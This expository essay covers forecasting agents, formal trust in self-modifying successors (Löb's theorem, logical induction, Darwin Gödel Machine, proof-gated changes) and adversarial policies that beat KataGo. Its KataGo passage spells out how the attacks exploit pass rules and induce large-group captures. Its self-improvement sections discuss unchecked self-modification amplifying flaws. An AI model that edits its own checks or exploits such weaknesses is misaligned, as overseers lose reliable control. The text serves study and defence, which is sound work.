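Several methods fall between the telephone call and the Martian's calculation. Audere's *Relative Abstracted Agency*, an online essay, ranks them from most to least reliant on the target's goals.

| Strategy | What the forecaster relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminalizing | The target's goals | An amateur predicting that the chess engine Stockfish will win |
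| Projecting | The target's goals, and the forecaster's own search for the best way to reach them | A competent player facing a setting of Stockfish that they can sometimes beat |
| Psychologizing | The same, adjusted for the target's habits and weaknesses | Kasparov giving up material to steer Deep Blue into the slow, strategic positions he thought it played badly |
| Mechanizing | A model of how this particular target works, without treating it as an agent | People predicting jellyfish |
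| Simulating | A detailed copy of the target | AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent |

The best strategy depends largely on how complex the target is, how much the forecaster knows about it, and how the two compare in ability. To simulate a complicated target well, any forecaster that fits in the universe needs a large share of the information that describes it. The target's goals are usually the best guide if it is much better than the forecaster at prediction and planning, and its mechanism is if it is much worse. Demski's Vingean agency also depends on the observer in this way, but the essay treats it as a matter of degree.

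The amateur's forecast takes almost no computation. Projecting takes more effort because the forecaster has to look for good moves, and it fails once the target finds moves that the forecaster can't. Psychologizing needs past observations, which can go out of date. For example, Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 but lost to an improved version in 1997. *Relative Abstracted Agency* also mentions a moral problem with simulation, which is that if an AI simulated a person in enough detail, the simulation might itself be someone whose welfare matters.

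The essay proposes a measure of how useful it is to treat a target as an agent. It supposes that the forecaster may ask one yes-or-no question, about either the target's physical state or its goals. The measure is the value of the best question about goals divided by the value of the best question about physical state. It should be below 1 for a rock and above 1 for an artificial superintelligence.

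A commenter asked how to separate the two kinds of question. This looks like a serious problem, because a question like "Does this driver's brain contain an intention to go to the airport?" belongs to both kinds. The measure also gives an odd result when the forecaster already knows the goal. Yudkowsky knows that his friend is driving him to the airport, so one more answer about the friend's goals might be worth nothing to him. The ratio would then be zero, even though he bases his forecast on the goal.

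### Testing whether something is an agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between goals and mechanisms into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that assigns outputs to inputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device descriptions under consideration, and $M_g$ the same for the agent descriptions. If we start by giving each type a 50% chance, Bayes' rule gives

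$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat if the temperature is below the target" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the target". At the other extreme, they give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a Go program. It reacts to each position without searching ahead, so it is a device in the everyday sense. But "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of it than a mechanical one, which is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers.

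They tried the calculation on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the cell in front of it, which still allows about $10^{14}$ rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one particular balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each type of description assigned to the triangle's path, so lower scores are better. A score one point lower means that the description made the path about 2.7 times as probable.

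| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls, turning when it faced one | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
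| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to 1 for the direct route and nearly 100,000 to 1 for the inefficient one. A longer, inefficient route can therefore be better evidence of a goal than a perfect one if the balloon is hard to reach by accident.

The verdicts depend heavily on which descriptions the test includes. The triangle that changed course counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without this, the agent score was 92.1, and the device description won easily. The wall-follower might have done better as an agent if "stay near the walls" had been one of the possible goals. The test compares only the agent and device descriptions, and both explained the random path poorly. It gave a 92% probability of a device, but simply giving each direction a 25% chance at every step would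 have scored 138.6, better than either description.

It also takes more computation than the forecasts it is meant to help with. To score the agent descriptions, the program first has to work out the best route from every cell to every balloon. Allowing for changes of goal then multiplies the rest of the work by 50, because the program tries 50 error rates. This is trivial on a small grid, but a passenger couldn't do this for every goal a driver might have.

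Orseau and colleagues also consider an ideal version that includes every computable device and gives more weight to shorter programs, however long they take to run. One of these programs could contain a general planning method and apply it to a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore needs at most a fixed amount of extra program, however long the behaviour continues. Like the Martian, an observer with unlimited computing power has little need to talk about goals. The difference between agents and devices matters again if the weighting also penalises slow programs.

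### Goals that fit any behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) presents a mathematical result that challenges the idea of finding agents by their behaviour. The paper describes a system only by how it responds to inputs. To interpret the system as an agent, McGregor, timorl and Virgo pair it with an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and it doesn't have to resemble the real one.

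They prove that for every deterministic behaviour, there is an environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In that environment, the system must do exactly what it does, and any deviation permanently removes its chance of success. The triangle running in circles is therefore a perfect agent whose goal requires it to run in those circles. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do just as well. But it still has a trivial interpretation, for example in an environment where success is equally likely whatever the system does.

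The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says this calls into question whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents the way Orseau and colleagues tried to. It does undermine any test that a system passes whenever *some* goal fits its behaviour. It is less of a problem for a test that favours simple goals, because describing the goal of running in exactly those circles requires specifying the whole path. But the result of such a test depends on which goals someone chooses to count as simple. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective.

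Like the lectern's desire to stay put, contrived goals don't help us forecast, because we would already have to know the behaviour to write them down. The goal of reaching the airport is useful because Yudkowsky can learn it before the drive begins, and because it applies to routes he has never seen. McGregor and colleagues concede that they can't yet use their framework to tell which of the permissible interpretations are better or more natural. They suspect the answer has to do with the limits on what real systems can compute.

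Their framework also shows how much can depend on stating a goal exactly. Suppose that a system's first attempt has a 90% chance of success, but the system can't tell whether it succeeded. On the second attempt, action A works only if the first attempt succeeded, and action B works only if it failed. A system whose goal is at least one success should choose B, which guarantees one, while A leaves the chance at 90%. A system whose goal is as many successes as possible should choose A, which gives it 1.8 on average instead of 1. If the first system chooses B and an observer assumes it has the second goal, the observer will conclude that the system thinks its first attempt probably failed.

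Limited memory can make even a well-understood driver unpredictable. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, the driver must take the second of two identical-looking exits to get home, but he can't remember whether he has already passed one. He fails if he always turns off, because he takes the first exit, or if he never does, because he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time. A passenger who knew his goal, his reasoning and the road still couldn't predict what he would do at the first exit, and would have to expect him to fail.

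Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead of comparing predictions of its behaviour. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't fully observe its situation.) They ask whether we can interpret the system's internal states as beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, and whether its actions are the best given those beliefs and some goal. Answering these questions requires detailed knowledge of the mechanism, which a passenger doesn't have.

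Passing Biehl and Virgo's test wouldn't justify predicting an outcome either, because the test requires beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct. A driver who reasoned perfectly from a map of the wrong city could pass the test but never reach the airport.

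## A program deciding whether to run a stronger successor

A program that is about to run a stronger version of itself can read the new version's code, so it may be able to prove that the new version will pursue the right goal. But by Vinge's principle, it still can't work out everything the new version will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, call reasoning under this restriction Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report*, which announced their paper on the subject, explains that they study it because, if AI systems become able to improve themselves, the first one's reasoning about its successors has to be reliable even when the successors are far more intelligent.

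Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that Deep Blue's programmers decided to run the program without knowing which moves it would play against Kasparov. They knew how it searched possible continuations, and concluded from this that its search was effective and aimed at winning. The problem also arises within a single program. A chess program deciding whether to search for another minute can't know in advance what it will find, but it shouldn't continue if the extra search would be aimed at losing.

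### Reasoning about every action at once

Suppose a successor will make 20 decisions with ten options each. The program deciding whether to run it, called the parent, can't check all $10^{20}$ possible sequences one by one. But the parent may be able to prove a statement that begins "for every action the successor might take", just as the proof about the thermostat covered all weather. Arbital's rule is that a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are logical phrases such as "for every".

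MIRI notes that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, violates this limit. Such an agent averages how well things would go across all the ways the world might be, weighted by probability. To do this for the option of running a successor, it has to know what the successor would do in each case. The theory assumes the agent is logically omniscient, so an agent with the successor's code would know this. The result that a better-informed expert does at least as well on average also assumes logical omniscience, so a parent can't simply appeal to it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore review work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors.

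### What the parent can prove by reading the code

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the basic construction in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves of building agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In *Seeking collaborators*, a later project description, a set of properties tiles if agents that have them, and whose successors have them, will never modify themselves in a way that changes those properties.

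Take a parent and a successor that share a goal $G$, such as never letting a greenhouse freeze. Let $T$ be a formal theory that contains arithmetic and a description of the greenhouse. The successor takes an action only if it has found a proof in $T$ that the action achieves $G$. Write $S(b)$ for "the successor takes action $b$", and $\Box_T\,\phi$ for "$T$ proves $\phi$". Then

$$\forall b:\; S(b) \to \Box_T\big(S(b) \to G\big)$$

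The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code and confirming that no action bypasses the check for a proof. This takes little computation, and the amount doesn't depend on how clever the successor is or how long it searches.

But the parent wants to know that the successor's actions will achieve $G$, and so far it knows only that the successor will have *proved* that they will. To get from one to the other, it needs

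$$\forall b:\; \Box_T\big(S(b) \to G\big) \to \big(S(b) \to G\big)$$

This states that any proof the successor finds is right about the greenhouse. If the parent can also establish that the successor will find an action to take, it can conclude that the greenhouse won't freeze. A person would probably accept the statement readily, since nobody would build a heating system on a theory they thought was false. But the parent, like the successor, acts only on proofs in $T$, so $T$ would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

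### Löb's theorem and the shrinking successors

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this kind of self-endorsement is almost always impossible. He proved that if any theory $T$ containing basic arithmetic proves "if $T$ proves $\phi$, then $\phi$", then $T$ already proves $\phi$.

To prove this, suppose that $T$ does prove "if $T$ proves $\phi$, then $\phi$". Using a technique of Gödel's, we can write a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\phi$". Now reason inside $T$:

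1. Suppose that $T$ proves $L$. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so $T$ also proves that it proves $L$.
2. From these two facts, $T$ proves $\phi$. By our first supposition, $\phi$ is therefore true.
3. So if $T$ proves $L$, then $\phi$. This is just what $L$ states, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
4. $T$ can check that proof as well, so it proves that $T$ proves $L$. Together with $L$, this gives $\phi$.

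If $\phi$ is "0 = 1", a theory that proves "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" also proves 0 = 1, which makes it useless. Löb's theorem means that the parent can rely on the successor's proofs only if $T$ could already show, without relying on them, that the successor's actions achieve $G$, and the design was meant to spare the parent that work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

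The parent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be an ordinary theory, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ extend $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve one that uses $T_4$, which can approve one that uses $T_3$. The series ends with an agent that uses $T_0$ and can't approve any successor of this kind. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* sums up the problem by saying that mathematical systems can prove only weaker systems sound.

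These successors are weaker only in their axioms. Each may still search faster and run on better hardware than its parent, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem had more computing power than the predictor but weaker axioms. Programmers could also begin with a very long series, but a program that started a million steps from the bottom and rewrote itself every second would reach the bottom in under 12 days.

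The parent could instead require only that the successor act on proofs in $T$ and impose the same requirement on its own successors. The parent could confirm this by reading the code, but it would then know that its successors follow a rule without having any reason of its own to expect that the rule protects the greenhouse. The requirement would also prevent every later version from adopting better mathematics.

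Full trust between equals would cause a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. If it trusted its successor completely, it could reason that the successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it can leave the job to the successor. The successor and every later version can reason the same way, so the button never gets pressed. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this the procrastination paradox. It shows that, in one model based on formal logic, naive designs either allow this mistake or fail to justify even obviously safe rewrites. A good solution therefore has to let an agent trust its successor enough to hand over the task without allowing every version to put it off.

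### A way round for goals with a time limit

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical ways around the obstacle. One, which they call parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol $\kappa$ to the theory for an unspecified whole number. New axioms state that if $\kappa$ is greater than 0, then whatever the theory proves about $\kappa$ is true of $\kappa - 1$. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the axioms guarantee that what the theory proves is true only after $\kappa$ is replaced by $\kappa - 1$.

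In a simplified version, each agent runs the greenhouse for an hour and then hands over to the next. An agent acts only if it has a proof that the greenhouse won't freeze during the next $\kappa$ hours. If $\kappa$ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If $\kappa$ is greater than 0, the parent knows that its successor will have such a proof, and can infer from this that the greenhouse won't freeze during the first $\kappa - 1$ hours after the handover. It checks its own hour directly, which brings the total to the $\kappa$ hours its rule requires. The successor can do the same using the same theory, so the agents don't get weaker with each generation.

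The new axioms are safe to add if the original theory was sound. When $\kappa$ is 0, they are trivially true, so the theory's theorems hold for 0. When $\kappa$ is 1, the axioms mean only that the theorems hold for 0, so the theorems hold for 1 as well, and the same argument extends to every larger number. Since the greenhouse won't freeze within $\kappa$ hours, however large $\kappa$ is, it will never freeze.

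The same rule would stop the agent with the button from putting off its task. To leave the button to a successor, it would need a proof that someone presses it within $\kappa$ steps. The proof has to cover the case where $\kappa$ is 0 and no time is left, so the agent must press the button itself. But the rule also forbids even one harmless delay, which suggests that the method is better suited to goals about avoiding something than to goals about eventually doing something.

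Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that such methods only partly resolve the underlying puzzles. They extend their agents to partly unknown deterministic environments and, very crudely, to probabilistic ones. They leave open what basic decision rule a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should use. *A simple model of the loebstacle* considers agents that all use the same formal system. Such agents need what it calls Löbian shortcuts to trust themselves, and its first result is about when self-trust fails.

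Fallenstein and Soares don't expect real agents to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. They use proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. Relying on proofs would also take a lot of computation in practice. Reading the successor's code takes little, but the successor has to find a proof before each action, and there is no general limit on how long that search can take.

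### Trusting one's own later beliefs

Löb's theorem is about proof, so it may not stop an agent from being confident in its successor without proving that the successor will succeed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

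The most developed theory of probabilities for mathematical statements is logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day the prices change, and a slow, reliable process proves a few more theorems. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices over time while risking only limited losses. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

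A logical inductor learns patterns long before it can verify individual cases. For example, if there is no quick way to predict a distant digit of π, it learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%. If a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, the inductor learns that too, without waiting for the program to finish. It can therefore be nearly certain that a program will print a digit from 0 to 9 without being able to predict which one. A forecaster who is sure what kind of outcome an agent will reach, but doesn't know what actions it will take, is in the same position.

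Garrabrant and colleagues prove a *self-trust* theorem about the reasoner's own later beliefs. Roughly, it states that

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

A logical inductor assigns a statement a probability of about 95% or more, given that it will later assign that statement more than 95%. This holds even if the statement's current probability is low. Apart from the approximation, the condition has the same form as Dorst and colleagues' Total Trust, with the later self as the expert. The later self can have done far more computation. On day 20, the theorem can apply to the beliefs of day $2^{20}$, about a million days later.

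*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) first shows that a logical inductor doesn't expect its probability for a statement to rise or fall on average. This property isn't enough, because a reasoner could have it and still think its later self would get everything backwards. Suppose it gives a statement 50% now, and is sure it will later give 0% if the statement is true and 100% if it is false. The average of its later probabilities is still 50%, but it shouldn't rely on them. The self-trust theorem rules out such cases.

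The full theorem has to be slightly weaker than the formula because of sentences like "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the reasoner learns that tomorrow's probability will be 50% or more, it knows the sentence is false and should give it a probability of about 0%, rather than 50%. The theorem avoids this conflict by blurring the threshold, so that the reasoner trusts its later probability when it learns that probability only approximately. If it learns the exact figure, it can still correct its later self about a paradoxical sentence.

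Logical inductors can also trust, to a limited degree, theories stronger than the one they start from. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that learns theorems from Peano arithmetic will come to expect no contradiction in ZFC within any proof length it can specify by a computable rule, though it will never become certain that ZFC is consistent outright. So a parent that reasons with probabilities isn't limited to successors with weaker mathematics, as the original tiling agents were.

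But the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as the days go on, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their bounds on the rate are poor. The definition of a logical inductor makes this limitation nearly unavoidable. A trader exploits the market only by making unlimited profits, and bad prices on a finite number of days can earn a trader only a limited profit. A logical inductor could therefore set absurd prices for its first million days and still qualify. A parent that has to decide today whether to run a successor can't know whether it is past that stage.

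The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it searches for a set of prices at which a combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. This limit is half a dollar on the first day and halves every day, so the total gain stays below one dollar. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices always exist, but to test one set of prices on 50 statements, the algorithm may have to consider $2^{50}$ combinations of true and false, or about $10^{15}$. The algorithm also doesn't choose actions or decide what is worth thinking about. The theorem about trusting later beliefs covers a reasoner's own beliefs, so a parent would need a further argument before applying it to a successor with different code.

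### Accepting a successor by test

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would accept only proved improvements to itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as rewriting its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. This is a stricter requirement than showing that a rewrite does no harm. The Löbian obstacle may affect the Gödel machine too. The machine could prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same answers, but to replace the part that searches for proofs, it might have to trust proofs it hasn't seen.

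A more immediate problem is that hardly any useful change to a modern AI system comes with a proof that it will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a program that uses a language model to write code. Giving the program another tool, such as one for running tests, seems likely to help. But it could make a model with different training perform worse, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen.

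Their Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that tells the model how to work, including its tools. The language model never changes, but the agent can edit the rest. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring so far, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
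2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and requests from Python projects, an agent that solves over 40% and ranks in the top two tries a further 140.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

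A low score makes an agent less likely to become a parent but doesn't disqualify it. This helped in the SWE-bench run, where two of the changes leading to the best agent lowered the score before later versions beat all earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench and 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. They then tested the best agents with other language models and on the other benchmark.

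| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
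| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Many of the changes were mundane. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, and a later one could view selected lines and replace specific text. Other agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best. In a version of the experiment where the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. Progress was also slower when the system kept only the latest agent, because one bad change held back all the agents that followed.

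The best SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but not as well as the leading commercial ones. The search took about two weeks and cost what Zhang and colleagues call significant fees for using the language models. If all 80 new agents had passed the first stage, they would have made 4,800 task attempts before any of the longer tests. A parent that could prove its successor was better wouldn't need to run any of these tests, but nobody knows how to write such a proof.

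### What a test score leaves unproved

One weakness of a score is that a search that picks the best of many noisy scores will favour agents that were lucky on the tasks it used. The Polyglot results show this, since the same agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but 16.5 on the full set. A score of 38% on 50 tasks also has a standard error of about 7 points. The tests with other language models are better evidence of a real improvement, because the search didn't use those models to score agents on SWE-bench.

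Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task. This is plausible for small changes to tools. But fixing a known bug is different from deciding what to change, and the score measures only the ability to fix bugs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the follow-ups that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys, drops this assumption. It guides the search with a measure based on a whole *clade*, an agent together with its descendants. This measure is more relevant to a parent deciding whether to run a successor, but estimating it requires results from the successor's descendants too.

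Other systems let more of the program change. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents couldn't alter the human-written rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a later system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and has improved performance in several domains. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, modifies its own tools while working on a task, so there is no separate stage at which a parent could decide whether to accept the new version.

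A test score is least informative about rare failures. Suppose a successor completes 200 test tasks without doing any damage. A successor with a 1.5% chance of doing damage on each task would still achieve this about one time in twenty, and over 10,000 real tasks it would do damage about 150 times. A proof that covers every action would rule out such failures, however rare, if its assumptions held.

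Small doubts also add up over generations. If each self-modification has an independent 1% chance of introducing a flaw that the tests miss, a series of 80 has about a 55% chance of introducing at least one. This is why researchers working on tiling agents look for trust that can pass through any number of successors. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks don't capture properties such as safety, the process could amplify a flaw from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They describe benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of general progress.

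### Self-modifications that carry their own proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes going back to proofs, but of a more modest claim. Programmers in the 1980s built languages in which a running program could change the rules for interpreting its own code. These languages were hard to reason about. In one such setting, two programs were safely interchangeable only if they differed in nothing but their variable names. Most researchers moved on to more restricted designs.

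Amin argues that proof checkers have become practical for large programs and that language models can now propose a change together with a proof that it is acceptable. In her design, a proposer suggests changes to a system, and a gate admits a change only if its proof passes. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a blind search, and nobody has to trust it, because only the small program that checks proofs has to be correct.

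Her main example is an interpreter whose rule for applying functions can be changed. The gate requires a proof, which the Lean proof checker verifies, that a change is a *conservative extension*. Roughly, the change can add new behaviour but must leave existing behaviour as it was. One proposal lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that the expression (2 3 4) gives 24. Adding 1 and 2 still gives 3, and the gate accepts the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result, turning that 3 into a 6. No valid proof exists for this proposal, so the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

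Admitted changes can build on one another, and the system remains a conservative extension of the original. The gate's own policy can also change, but only if another gate one level up approves it. This seems to avoid the Löbian obstacle because each change arrives with its proof, so the system doesn't have to endorse proofs it hasn't seen. The people who built the system assume that Lean is sound.

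Another advantage is that the proposer does the work of finding a proof, which can take a great deal of computation. Checking the finished proof usually takes much less. A Gödel machine, by contrast, has to search for proofs itself, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has to run every candidate on at least ten tasks and promising ones on up to 200.

The gate's guarantee is limited, because a conservative extension needn't be an improvement, and a policy like this would block a correction to any result that the original system got wrong. Amin lists as an open question which combinations of system and gate can't work together at all. Her example also defines exactly what each program should do, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's tasks don't. A gate might certify that a new editing tool changes only the lines it is told to change, but finding out whether the tool helps a language model fix bugs would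 still take a test, because nobody has a formal definition of that.

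## Superhuman Go programs and the opponents that beat them

A Go program earns its record against opponents who can look for its weaknesses, whereas a benchmark is a fixed list of tasks. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Everyone knew AlphaGo would try to win, so the forecasts depended on how good people thought it was.

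### The forecasts before AlphaGo's match

About two weeks before his match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He based this on the games from the previous October, when AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. He thought AlphaGo had played slightly below his own level and hadn't had enough time to improve, the journalist Youkyung Lee reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016). Lee Sedol added that in a year or two the result would be really hard to guess.

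His view of the October games may have been right, and other experts had found mistakes in them too. But those games were five months old, and the public didn't know how much AlphaGo had improved since. It is also hard to judge a player's strength from a 5–0 win over a much weaker opponent.

By the day before the match, Lee Sedol was less sure of a clean sweep. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, an explanation of the algorithm had persuaded him that it might have acquired some human intuition. *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* (Yoon, 2016) quotes him as saying he might lose a game through a human mistake. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the project that solved checkers, also expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the two sides had an equal chance.

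AlphaGo won 4–1. If we treat the games as independent, we can estimate how strongly this counts against each forecast. Lee Sedol had to give himself at least a 69% chance in each game to think he would probably win 5–0 or 4–1. At 69%, his chance of losing 4–1 or worse was only about 4%. At even odds, it was 19%, so the result is much weaker evidence against Hajin Lee's forecast.

### Surprising moves and a surprising result

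Most professionals wouldn't have considered AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as defying centuries of conventional wisdom, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) says that several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. But AlphaGo had already won the first game. Anyone who had concluded from that win that AlphaGo was the stronger player could be astonished by move 37 and still expect it to win, which it did.

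Some of AlphaGo's moves looked like mistakes because commentators had its goal slightly wrong. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, so it sometimes gave up points when it was ahead.

Lee Sedol won the fourth game, a surprising result reported in Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016). Commentators had begun to think his position was hopeless when he played move 78, which the top professional Gu Li said he hadn't foreseen. AlphaGo replied badly while estimating its chance of winning at 70%. By move 87, that estimate had collapsed. AlphaGo then made a series of poor moves and eventually resigned.

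After three straight losses, a win for Lee Sedol was unlikely but not extraordinary. A forecaster who began by treating every possible win rate as equally likely would have given AlphaGo an 80% chance of winning the fourth game. But the record couldn't show which positions would cause AlphaGo trouble. The commentator David Ormerod suspected that its search had dismissed the line of play containing Lee Sedol's move as not worth examining. If so, AlphaGo lost because of a specific weakness in its search, and another opponent might be able to find a similar one by looking for it.

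### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The amount of search before each move is measured in *visits*. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move.

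They trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, as follows:

1. The adversary started with a random network, much smaller than KataGo's, and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
2. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but couldn't inspect its internal weights.
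3. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass, by getting KataGo to pass when the rules gave the adversary more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the adversary's last move in these games, KataGo's network estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5%, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, this adversary lost every game.

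The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a second adversary with a completely different strategy. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The table shows the second adversary's results against KataGo without the patch.

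| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more helps KataGo, but even with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost most of its games to an adversary using only 600.

Yet amateurs, even novices, can beat this adversary, because it plays normal Go badly. This is an extreme case of the circular results that ratings can't represent. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, even at 512 visits, is over 600 points above the best human. Adding the two leads would put the adversary more than 1,200 points above the best human, whose expected score against it would be less than 1 in 1,000. Wang and colleagues'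 estimates of KataGo's strength also assume that results aren't circular, which may be reasonable for ordinary opponents but is badly wrong for this one.

People can copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that someone else had set up on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

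Pelrine could predict both his opponent's mistake and the result, even though it was the better player by any ordinary measure. A weaker player who knows about a specific flaw can therefore forecast better than someone who knows only the stronger player's record.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

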